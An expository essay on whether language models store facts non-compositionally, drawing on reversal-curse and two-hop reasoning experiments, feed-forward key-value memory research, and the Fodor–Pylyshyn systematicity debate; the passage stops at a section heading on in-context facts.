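# The reversal curse and two-hop failures as evidence that language models store facts non-compositionally

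## How a language model holds and uses facts

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text. This training teaches them many facts, which they usually recall when asked directly. They do worse when a question reverses a learned fact or requires two learned facts in sequence.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but did not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied questions that need two facts. They trained several models on invented statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. The models learned the separate facts. On new questions of the form "In which city was Russ's spouse born?",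 they did well if they first wrote out who the spouse was, but no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

Some researchers conclude from such failures that a model stores each fact as a separate entry, with no shared parts from which it could derive a reversed or combined fact. They also conclude that this is why changing one fact in a model does not change the facts that follow from it. Others reply that the failures may come from how training presented the facts, the order of the network's layers, or the design of the tests. They point out that the same models do combine separately learned facts under some conditions.

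### Next-token prediction, weights and activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next, given the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each run yields one token, using only the network's weights and the text in front of it.

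Training uses the same prediction task, but with the next word known. The network receives the opening of a real sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make "Seattle" slightly more probable. The model learns a fact only because it helps predict the next word, in whatever order the text presents it.

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, so they vary with the text. A stored fact is one the model learned in training and holds in its weights. An in-context fact appears in the text the model is reading, and the model holds it only in its activations.

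Both failures concern stored facts. According to Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, and the models that Balesni and colleagues trained could combine two invented facts when both were in the same prompt. So the models can reverse or combine facts, at least when the prompt contains them, but they often cannot do so with facts stored in their weights during training.

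### Layers, and what happens when a model writes out its steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that consists of a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an older model that much of the research on facts uses, has 48. Each token enters the stack as a vector, that is, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

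$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that lets a token take in information from the tokens before it (never from those after it). The term $m$ comes from the feed-forward part, a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Researchers also call it an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. After the last layer, one more operation converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next one.

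In a single run, a model applies its layers once and in order, so layer 11 can use what layer 10 computes, but layer 9 cannot. Balesni and colleagues apply this to questions that combine two facts. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" without intermediate text, the network must first identify John Lennon, the bridge entity that the question does not name, and then get from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If the fact about the performer is stored in layer 20 and the fact about the spouse in layer 10, the network identifies Lennon too late to use the layer that could have supplied Ono. A model could therefore hold both facts and answer a question about each correctly, yet fail to combine them. The argument assumes that each fact is stored at a definite depth, which is itself disputed.

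Writing out the middle step removes the difficulty. The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought, and in the Russ example they amount to one sentence: "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." Once the model has written "Hay", the name is part of the input to the next run. That run starts again from the first layer, so every layer is available for the second lookup. The model can now read the first fact from its context instead of recalling it from storage.

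In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe this as extending the model's computation beyond its layers. Latent composition, which means combining stored facts inside the network without writing anything down, has to fit within a fixed number of layers. Pan and colleagues report a theoretical result that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve inherently serial problems in which the computation grows with the size of the input. But two lookups are a short sequence, and Llama 3 8B, one of the models that failed on Russ's spouse, has 32 layers, so the number of layers alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Which layers hold which facts could still matter.

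### Why experimenters invent facts

Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the first phase of training, which consists of next-token prediction on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then updates the same weights using a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Facts from pretraining make poor test material because nobody can be sure what the model read. A model that correctly names the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have looked up the performer and then the spouse. It may also have taken a shortcut, which means getting a two-hop answer right without using both facts, if it read a page that mentions "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together. Balesni and colleagues point out that filtering a pretraining corpus for every such page is notoriously difficult. The celebrity questions have the same weakness, so Berglund and colleagues call the conclusions from them tentative.

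Using fictitious facts lets experimenters control how each fact appears in the training data. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the name and description in the same order. They used paraphrases because earlier work had found that models generalise better from facts presented in many wordings. If a model then fails on the reversed question, the wording of a single sentence is unlikely to be the cause.

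Two-hop questions need a more careful design. Balesni and colleagues made 693 triplets like Russ–Hay–Showing. For 450 of them, the training data included both separate facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without the middle step, to give the model every chance to learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the two separate facts, and the model was tested on the two-hop questions. With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, the training set had 68,580 items. A correct direct answer about the held-out triplets could hardly have come from anything but the two facts.

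Invented facts are good at ruling out false successes but much less good at ruling out false failures, because the training on them is artificial. A pretraining fact appears in many kinds of documents over a long training run, whereas Russ and Hay appear only in templates, late in training. Balesni and colleagues warn about this themselves. Their models often succeeded when one of the two facts came from pretraining and only the other was invented, so a failure on purely invented facts may tell us about fine-tuning but little about how models hold facts in general.

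### Three tools for looking inside

Right and wrong answers leave the mechanism open, so researchers also examine activations directly.

A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word.

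The logit lens takes the vector at a middle layer and applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last one, so it needs no extra classifier. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gave "France" as the top token at layer 20, with "Paris" third. The reading is approximate because later layers may overwrite what the lens shows, and may use information that doesn't appear among the top tokens.

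Patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher saves an activation from a run on one prompt, then swaps it in at the matching place in a run on a second prompt. Lincroft and colleagues moved the same layer-20 vector into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris. The vector therefore carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to produce its city, although the lens had ranked "France" above "Paris".

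### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The idea that models hold facts as entries has a definite technical source. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, observed that the feed-forward part of a layer has nearly the same form as a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, they write it as

$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

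Here $x$ is the incoming vector, and $K$ and $V$ are two matrices of weights. The layer compares $x$ with each row $k_i$ of the first matrix, called a key. The function $f$ (typically one that sets negative numbers to zero) turns each comparison into a strength. The layer then multiplies the corresponding row $v_i$ of the second matrix, called a value, by that strength and adds up the results. For example, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours "while" as the next word. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies this interpretation to neurons involved in arithmetic.

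Meng and colleagues proposed how a subject might serve as the key to a stored fact. When a network processes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the vector at the last token of "Space Needle" encodes the subject. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network use this vector as a key, and the value they add carries properties of the Space Needle, including its city. Attention in the upper layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes "Seattle" probable. Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate memory, but in this account a key is a pattern across many neurons, so a single matrix can hold many overlapping associations. Each association runs in one direction, so the matrix that maps the Space Needle's key to a value containing Seattle provides no obvious way to get from Seattle back to the Space Needle.

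The evidence came from a form of patching. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6. This locates the lookup only roughly, because in practice experimenters restore several neighbouring layers together. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) shows a Space Needle example with a window of ten layers.

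In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) later traced prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" through GPT-2 and GPT-J and found three stages. First, early feed-forward layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token. For "Iron Man", this vector was associated with "Marvel", "Avenger", "Stark", "suit" and "armor". Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the prompt's final token. Attention then uses the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple". On this account, the model retrieves many attributes of the subject and selects among them, rather than fetching one entry for each pair of subject and relation, and the attention layers' parameters store some of the mapping from subject to attribute.

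The word "entry" also makes storage sound tidier than the measurements show. In the 16-layer model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied, a typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in each layer, and in at least about 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. The location also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the familiar pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward ones. That result is less firm than it sounds, because one of their tests cut those attention layers out of the path and barely changed the outcome. They needed a more drastic intervention to confirm it.

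Researchers disagree about whether feed-forward layers store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) takes the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that they do. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call the key-value account of facts "at best, an oversimplification". They applied an existing search method for finding the neurons behind facts to grammar in BERT, an older language model. It traced the difference between "this" and "these" to two neurons. If the method works as well on plurals as on facts such as the capital of Canada, its success with facts is poor evidence that those neurons hold knowledge. Niu and colleagues prefer to say that the layers store patterns of token expression. They accept that editing feed-forward weights changes what a model outputs about a subject, but doubt that this replaces a fact.

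## What compositional storage means and what it predicts

In compositional storage, facts share reusable parts, so a model can work out reversed and combined facts from the basic ones. Even if we knew exactly which layers hold which facts, we still wouldn't know whether those facts share any parts. The definition combines three separate claims, and a model could satisfy one but not another.

One claim is that the model stores a fact as a single entry that it can recall in either direction. If so, a model that learns "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can name the film given the director, or the director given the film. Reversal tests bear most directly on this claim.

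Another is that the model has one representation of each entity, which serves as both the output of one lookup and the input of the next. When a model looks up Russ's spouse, it produces an internal vector for Hay. If the birthplace lookup works only from a different vector for Hay, the model stores both facts but cannot combine them to work out that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. Two-hop questions about separately learned facts test for a shared representation. Chain of thought avoids this problem too, because the model then reads Hay's name as input.

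The remaining claim is that the model computes derived facts instead of storing them. It would then have no separate entry for "Russ's spouse was born in Showing". Two-hop questions that did not appear in training can test this, provided that no shortcut is available. Edits can test it too. If an edit changes the birthplace of Hay, Russ's spouse, the model's answer to where Russ's spouse was born will change if it is computed, but stay the same if it is stored separately.

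An office directory that lists each person's boss by name makes it easy to combine facts but hard to look them up in reverse. Each name refers to the same person throughout, so a reader can find Bob's boss's boss from two entries. But the directory has no index of subordinates, so finding out whom Ann manages requires reading every entry. A language model that worked like this directory would fail reversal tests and pass two-hop ones, so the reversal curse alone is weak evidence about whether models can combine facts.

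The failures may still have a common cause. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that a transformer represents an entity one way when it reads the name as a subject and another way when it predicts the name as an answer. When they replaced each entity's tokenized name with a single vector, standard transformers trained on both directions of some facts learned to reverse other facts they had seen in only one direction. If the conjecture is right, a failed reversal may point to a missing shared representation rather than a fact stored in only one direction.

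### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the idea that thought needs reusable parts to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple connected units. They start by observing that mental abilities come in families, which they call systematicity. For example, any English speaker who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence but not the other, since one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest.

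Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that thoughts have constituents. If the thought that John loves the girl contains parts for John, for loving and for the girl, then anyone who can form it already has the parts needed for the thought that the girl loves John. The explanation also assumes the principle of compositionality, that a part makes roughly the same contribution to every expression it occurs in. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket". In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn examine, the node for one thought shares no parts with the node for another, so a network could just as easily have one thought without the other. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, though a network might implement a system that does have constituents.

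Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. A mind whose language had exactly four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb) could produce all the right behaviour from a list of them, which is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language. But the list would not explain why every such mind has all four. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, compositionality is a property of representations, a point that *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also makes. Tests of language models measure answers, so drawing conclusions about storage from those answers requires a further inference.

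The reversal curse is closer to a failure of what Fodor and Pylyshyn call the systematicity of inference than to a failure of systematicity in thought. They argue that a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to infer it from "P and Q". By the same reasoning, a mind that can reverse one stored fact should be able to reverse others like it. Systematicity in thought means that whoever can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John", although the first does not imply the second. GPT-4 can process the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", even though it did not produce his name from memory when asked who her son is.

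Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that people learn some things as lists. People learn vocabulary much as they would learn a phrase book, since knowing "cat" doesn't help them learn "deciduous conifer". Basic facts are similar. Knowing which city the Eiffel Tower is in doesn't tell you which city the Space Needle is in, so even a perfectly compositional store needs a separate entry for each. Their argument therefore applies only to facts that follow from other facts.

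One of their footnotes comes close to Wang and Sun's conjecture. In it, they consider a scheme with one primitive symbol for John as the one who loves and an unrelated one for John as the one loved. Under that scheme, nothing explains why a mind that has one symbol should have the other.

### The connectionist reply

The main reply is that the 1988 argument relies on the wrong kind of network. In its chief example, each concept has its own node. In a network with distributed representations, a concept is a pattern over many units, and the pattern can vary with the concept's place in a sentence. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, adds that the argument would also rule out compositional representations in networks that implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a symbol-manipulating computer, yet everyone agrees that those networks can have them.

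In an experiment, Chalmers trained one network to compress 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts into patterns over 13 units. Another network learned from 75 of the pairs to turn a compressed active sentence into the compressed passive one without unpacking it into words. It then correctly converted all 50 remaining active sentences, which a lookup table of the training pairs could not have done. The passive-to-active version did equally well. The task is a kind of reversal, but the network received each sentence as input, so the result resembles GPT-4 reversing a fact in its prompt. It doesn't show what happens to a fact held only in weights.

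Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already objected that showing an architecture can be systematic does not explain why minds always are. They argued that the same architecture could be wired so that the ability to represent aRb came with an entirely unrelated ability. Chalmers answers that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either. The relevant question is whether systems of this kind become systematic under the conditions in which they normally develop.

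A version of the same objection applies to symbolic systems. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Aizawa's argument that a machine can compute over symbols such as "John", "Mary" and "loves" without any guarantee of systematic relations between its representations. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can contrive a rule that restricts a symbol to first place, but consider it an extra complication that needs its own justification. Either way, a model whose representations share parts may still fail the tests because it lacks a procedure for recombining those parts.

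Researchers still disagree about how compositional neural networks are. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds the evidence for compositionality more positive in large language models than in earlier networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained specifically to apply invented words in new combinations, and found that it behaved unsystematically even on many problems like those it was trained on. That model gets examples of the invented language in its input, so the result is about rules inferred from context and has little direct bearing on stored facts.

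### One thousand people with twenty relations each

Suppose a model has learned about 1,000 people. Each has 20 relations to others in the group, such as boss, mother and best friend, with one person per relation. That makes 20,000 basic facts. A two-hop question names a person and two relations, as in "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?", so there are 1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 such questions. A model that composes facts can answer all the basic and two-hop questions from 20,000 stored entries, but a model that doesn't needs a separate entry for each question, or 420,000 in total.

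Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, express the two-hop part of this comparison in bits. With $|N|$ people and $|R|$ relations, the requirements are

$$|N||R|^2\log_2|N| \quad\text{for separate answers,}\qquad |N||R|\log_2|N| \quad\text{for a reusable lookup.}$$

Naming one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so storing the answers separately takes about 4 million bits, while the reusable lookup takes about 200,000. Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated that a transformer can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, a model with 500,000 parameters could not hold all the separate answers. If it still answered correctly, it would have to be reusing stored facts.

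A model that does not compose need not be large, because it may fail to answer most two-hop questions and succeed on those whose answers appeared in its training data.

Changing one basic fact, so that Bob's boss is Carl instead of Ann, affects two groups of two-hop questions. Twenty questions use that fact as their first step, such as those about Bob's boss's mother or Bob's boss's best friend. Others use it as their second step. If Bob is Dana's best friend, the answer to "Who is Dana's best friend's boss?" has to change as well. The 20,000 basic facts point to 1,000 people, so an average of 20 point to each person. An edit should therefore change about 40 answers on average, minus the occasional answer that stays the same because, for example, Ann and Carl have the same best friend. The number varies widely from person to person. If 300 facts point to someone, changing one fact about that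 person should change about 320 answers.

Rewriting only the entry for Bob's boss changes all 40 if the store is compositional, and none of them if it isn't.

Johnston and colleagues propose an arrangement between these two. Because layers run in a fixed order, a transformer may store each fact twice, in early layers for use as a first step and in later layers for use as a second, which takes 40,000 entries. Such a model does compute derived facts, but without the later copy it can't use a fact as a second step, even if it can answer the basic question directly.

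Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on fictional profiles of this kind, with 17 relations between people. The two-copy account best fitted both the capacity the models needed and which held-out questions they answered. With chain of thought, the measurements suggested that the models had learned each fact only once. The researchers do not regard the capacity evidence as conclusive, and their probes failed to recover the intermediate answers.

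The three arrangements predict different results for the 1,000-person example:

| Arrangement | Entries | Two-hop questions it answers without training on them | Two-hop answers that change after rewriting one entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate answers | 420,000 | None | 0 |
| Two copies of each fact | 40,000 | Those whose facts it has learned in the positions they need | 20 for the early copy, about 20 for the later one |
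| One reusable entry per fact | 20,000 | All | About 40 |

An edit that changes only 20 of 40 answers would be a partial failure, but it would still be evidence against the model storing each answer separately.

### Other reasons a model might fail

A failed test is consistent with non-compositional storage, but it may also have other explanations. The model may have the fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it when asked, just as the directory contains the names of Ann's subordinates but has no index to them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li on when memorised facts become extractable, which distinguishes memorising a fact from being able to retrieve it. Millière and Buckner note more generally that an error does not always show that a capacity is absent. For example, people make grammatical errors because of limited memory or attention.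 Millière and Buckner also warn that such explanations need independent evidence, because otherwise they can be used to defend any theory against any result.

Training may also never have covered the direction in question. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the curse partly to the training objective. Predicting the next word of "A is B" does not train the model to produce A after B.

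The network may fail two-hop questions because it runs out of layers, as in the example of Lennon and Ono. If so, success depends on which layer stores a fact, and a copy in a later layer should fix the failure.

A model may also fail to combine facts because they appeared in too few contexts during training. Facts learned only from templates could remain tied to those templates. Results vary even for widely known facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that the best models succeeded on over 80 percent of two-hop questions with a country as the bridge entity but only about 6 percent of those with a year. Countries may appear in more varied contexts than years, though other differences between the questions could also explain the gap. Any single description of how these models store facts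 would need to account for it.

If the failures come from the training objective or from too few contexts, the tested model may still store facts non-compositionally, because nothing in its training led it to store them differently. These explanations, if true, would undermine only the wider claim that language models have to store facts this way. Explanations based on retrieval or layer order would also undermine the claim that the tested model does so.

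This suggests that a failure is evidence for non-compositional storage, rather than for a rival explanation, when it persists after experimenters remove the cause the rival proposes and keep the derived fact out of training. The model must answer each basic question correctly. It must also have been trained on the same kind of reversal or combination with other facts, and on the tested facts in varied contexts. For a two-hop question, the second fact must also be available in layers after the first lookup. The experiment with Russ and Hay meets part of this standard, because the models practised on other triplets, but it does not control which layers hold the facts.

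Further training offers another check. Suppose the model fails on the 400,000 two-hop questions and the experimenters then train it on the answers to 1,000 of them. If it learns only those 1,000, it has stored them as separate entries. If it also begins to answer the rest, it has learned to compute the answers. The second result would show what the architecture can learn, but not how the model stored its facts before, because the extra training may have changed the storage.

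### From recall to failed edits

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that if a model recalls complex facts instead of inferring them, editing only the basic facts can never be enough, because the changes cannot propagate. Their running example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is Lula". A model that infers this first identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalls his mother, so editing his mother's name should change the answer. If the model stores the whole sentence as a separate fact, the edit leaves that fact unchanged.

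An edit can fail to propagate even in a model that infers derived answers from basic facts, so a failure does not show that the model stores those answers separately. The edit may have changed only one of two copies of the fact, or it may have changed the model's output for one wording without replacing the fact, which is the doubt that Niu and colleagues raise about weight edits. Successful propagation is more informative. If an edit to a basic fact changes the right derived answers, and has not simply made the new name more probable everywhere, the model cannot have been relying only on separate entries for those answers.

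The condition can also hold for some of a model's answers and not others. Yang and colleagues expect a model's prediction to combine several routes, from word co-occurrence to multi-step inference. In the 1,000-person example, a model might infer 15 of the 40 affected answers and recall the other 25, so even a perfectly executed edit would update only the 15 it infers.

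## Testing whether a model can reverse a fact it has learned

In a reversal test, researchers train a model on facts stated in one order and then ask about them in the other. Berglund and colleagues designed the standard version in 2023, and several later studies reuse their data.

### Invented celebrities, with each fact in one order

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions of celebrities who don't exist. Each description fits only one person. They divided the facts at random into three groups of 30:

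- Name-first facts always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
- Description-first facts always put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
- Helper facts appear in both orders, in separate sentences. They give the model a chance to learn that such facts occur both ways round, and the researchers do not test them.

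Each fact is paraphrased 30 times for each order in which it appears, giving a training set of 3,600 sentences. Half of these sentences are about the helper facts. Each sentence is a separate training document, so no document mentions two celebrities.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on this set, three times each. They then tested the name-first and description-first facts in both orders, using prompts whose wording did not appear in training. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly.

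For description-first facts, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description 0.1 percent of the time when prompted with the name. For name-first facts, it scored 50.0 percent in the trained order and 0.0 percent in reverse.

Exact matching may understate how well the model reverses description-first facts, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Name-first facts avoid this problem because the reversed answer is a short name. But the model got only half of those prompts right in the trained order, and facts it never learned can't be used to test reversal. Still, if it could reverse just a tenth of the facts it did recall, it would have scored about 5 percent instead of zero.

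Models still failed to reverse facts after Berglund and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, tried a Llama model, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 sentences. On the larger set, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9 percent on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0 percent in reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* repeated the name-first test on two Llama models and two GLM models, all trained to predict the next token. The four models scored between 59 and 72 percent in the trained order, and all scored zero in reverse.

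Berglund and colleagues also ran an experiment with instructions instead of biographies. They trained some Llama-1 models on sentences of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", and others on "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". The training data had instructions for 1,100 question–answer pairs, and for 1,000 of them it also had an example of the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100, models scored above 80 percent if the instruction had put the question first and below 7 percent if it had put the answer first. The researchers attribute the few correct answers in the answer-first case to chance, since a model can sometimes be right by repeating a related answer from training.

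### Comparing the right name with a random one

Exact match scores only the answer a model produces. Suppose training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" made her name a thousand times more probable when the model is given the description, but another name was still more probable. The model would score zero even though it had learned something about the reverse direction.

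Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability that each model gave to the correct name after the description with the probability it gave to a random name from the training set. They tested the 30 name-first facts in each of the 12 fine-tuned models, averaging over ten prompts per fact. The difference was not significant in any model on either of two statistical tests. The average gaps in natural log-probability were all below 1, whereas a thousandfold advantage would be a gap of about 6.9.

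This is a stronger result than a zero on exact match because the test is much easier to pass. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it might fail to state a conclusion even if it had drawn it. But people who write a fact in one order often write it in the other order too. A model that had learned this pattern should give the reversed sentence at least a little more probability after training on the original.

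The comparison isn't quite neutral, though. In 11 of the 12 models, the random name scored slightly higher than the right one. A later experiment suggests a possible reason. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrities and found that it always favoured names that had followed a description in training, whatever description they gave it. The right name for a name-first fact never followed a description in training. If some of the random names did, they had an advantage that could hide a small gain for the right name but would be unlikely to hide a large one.

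### Real celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested facts that GPT-4 had learned in pretraining. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It answered correctly 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. It named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for 33 percent of the pairs.

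The 79 percent covers all the questions about parents, whereas the 33 percent covers only the pairs that GPT-4 itself had supplied. Its score for naming the parent in those pairs is 100 percent because that is how they were chosen. This selection favours the child-to-parent direction. If the researchers had started from parents whose children GPT-4 could name, the gap might have been smaller or even reversed.

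The researchers acknowledge other confounds in the test. GPT-4's training text probably mentioned Tom Cruise before his mother far more often than the reverse, so the model was trained more on one order than the other. GPT-4 might also have avoided naming people's children because OpenAI had trained it to protect personal information. To check for this, the researchers tested Llama-1 models that had no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the imbalance in the training text could.

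*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge (2026)* removes the unequal practice while keeping real-life names. It randomly pairs these names as husbands and wives or as parents and children, with 100 pairs for each task, and trains a model on one direction only. Accuracy in the other direction stayed at zero.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The GPT-4 figures are now out of date. The closest recent measurement on real facts is in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, rather than celebrities' parents, and asked about each fact in both directions. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question asks which band played its first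 gig at the Boardwalk. For each model, the comparison included only facts that the model could complete when given the Wikipedia text leading up to them.

GPT-5, answering without intermediate steps, recalled 82.9 percent of these facts when asked directly and 74 percent in reverse. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse.

A gap of 9 points, though far smaller than the gap between 96.7 and 0.1 percent, doesn't show that newer models can reverse facts they learned in only one direction. Text about a well-known band is likely to state the same fact in both directions, so GPT-5 may have learned both. The selection also favours the direct order, because completing the Wikipedia text is a direct question. Since the training data is unknown, the size of the gap is weak evidence about the mechanism.

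A model from 2025 still fails to reverse facts when researchers control its training data. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on three sets of facts, including the invented celebrities. With ordinary next-token training, its reverse accuracy stayed near zero on all three, even though the training data included many other facts in both directions. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on 1,000 entities with 20 relations each. They withheld only the reversals of 200 facts from the 40,000 sentences that cover every fact in both directions. The model still scored near zero on those 200 reversals after training on almost 20,000 other facts in both directions.

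### Evidence beyond fine-tuning

The failure could still be a peculiarity of fine-tuning on artificial sentences, but two other lines of work from 2023 make this unlikely.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied pretrained models using influence functions, which estimate how much adding a particular text to the training data would change a model's probability for a given output. The texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before Washington's name.

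One test measured how much training sentences about an invented country influenced the completion "Zorald Pfaff" after "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that put the office before the name had high influence across many wordings, but "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less. Deleting the part about the presidency from that reversed sentence did not change its influence, so the influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone and not from the information about who held the office.

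Translation showed the same effect. When a prompt asked for a translation from English to Mandarin, swapping the order of the two languages in a training text generally cut that text's influence by a factor of ten or more. In one published example, the influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin half alone scored 0.020.

These estimates are approximations that hold near the model's final weights. Grosse and colleagues point out that a model might still learn to generalise across word orders through changes over a whole training run, which the method would miss.

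In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and of up to 5 million in larger experiments. Each biography begins with the person's name and gives six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. The researchers then trained the models to answer reversed questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a certain date in Princeton, and tested them on the other half.

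Accuracy on the other half was close to zero, even on the easiest question, which listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It was also close to zero when the training text described each person in five wordings, with the sentences shuffled and the full name repeated in every sentence. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the first mention of the name.

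This experiment comes close to the standard for treating a failure as evidence about storage. The models saw each fact in varied sentences and could practise the reversed question on tens of thousands of other people. In the same researchers' companion study, models trained on similarly varied biographies correctly answered more than 96 percent of questions in the ordinary direction. The experiment can't settle whether richer text would change the result, since every biography contains little beyond the same six kinds of attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li go further and call the failure a fundamental limitation of generative language models.

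They also found that GPT-4 could produce the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 percent of the time but the preceding sentence only 0.8 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because people also find it hard to recite a memorised text backwards, and a sentence cannot be deduced from the one after it in the way that "B is A" can be deduced from "A is B".

### When the fact is in the prompt

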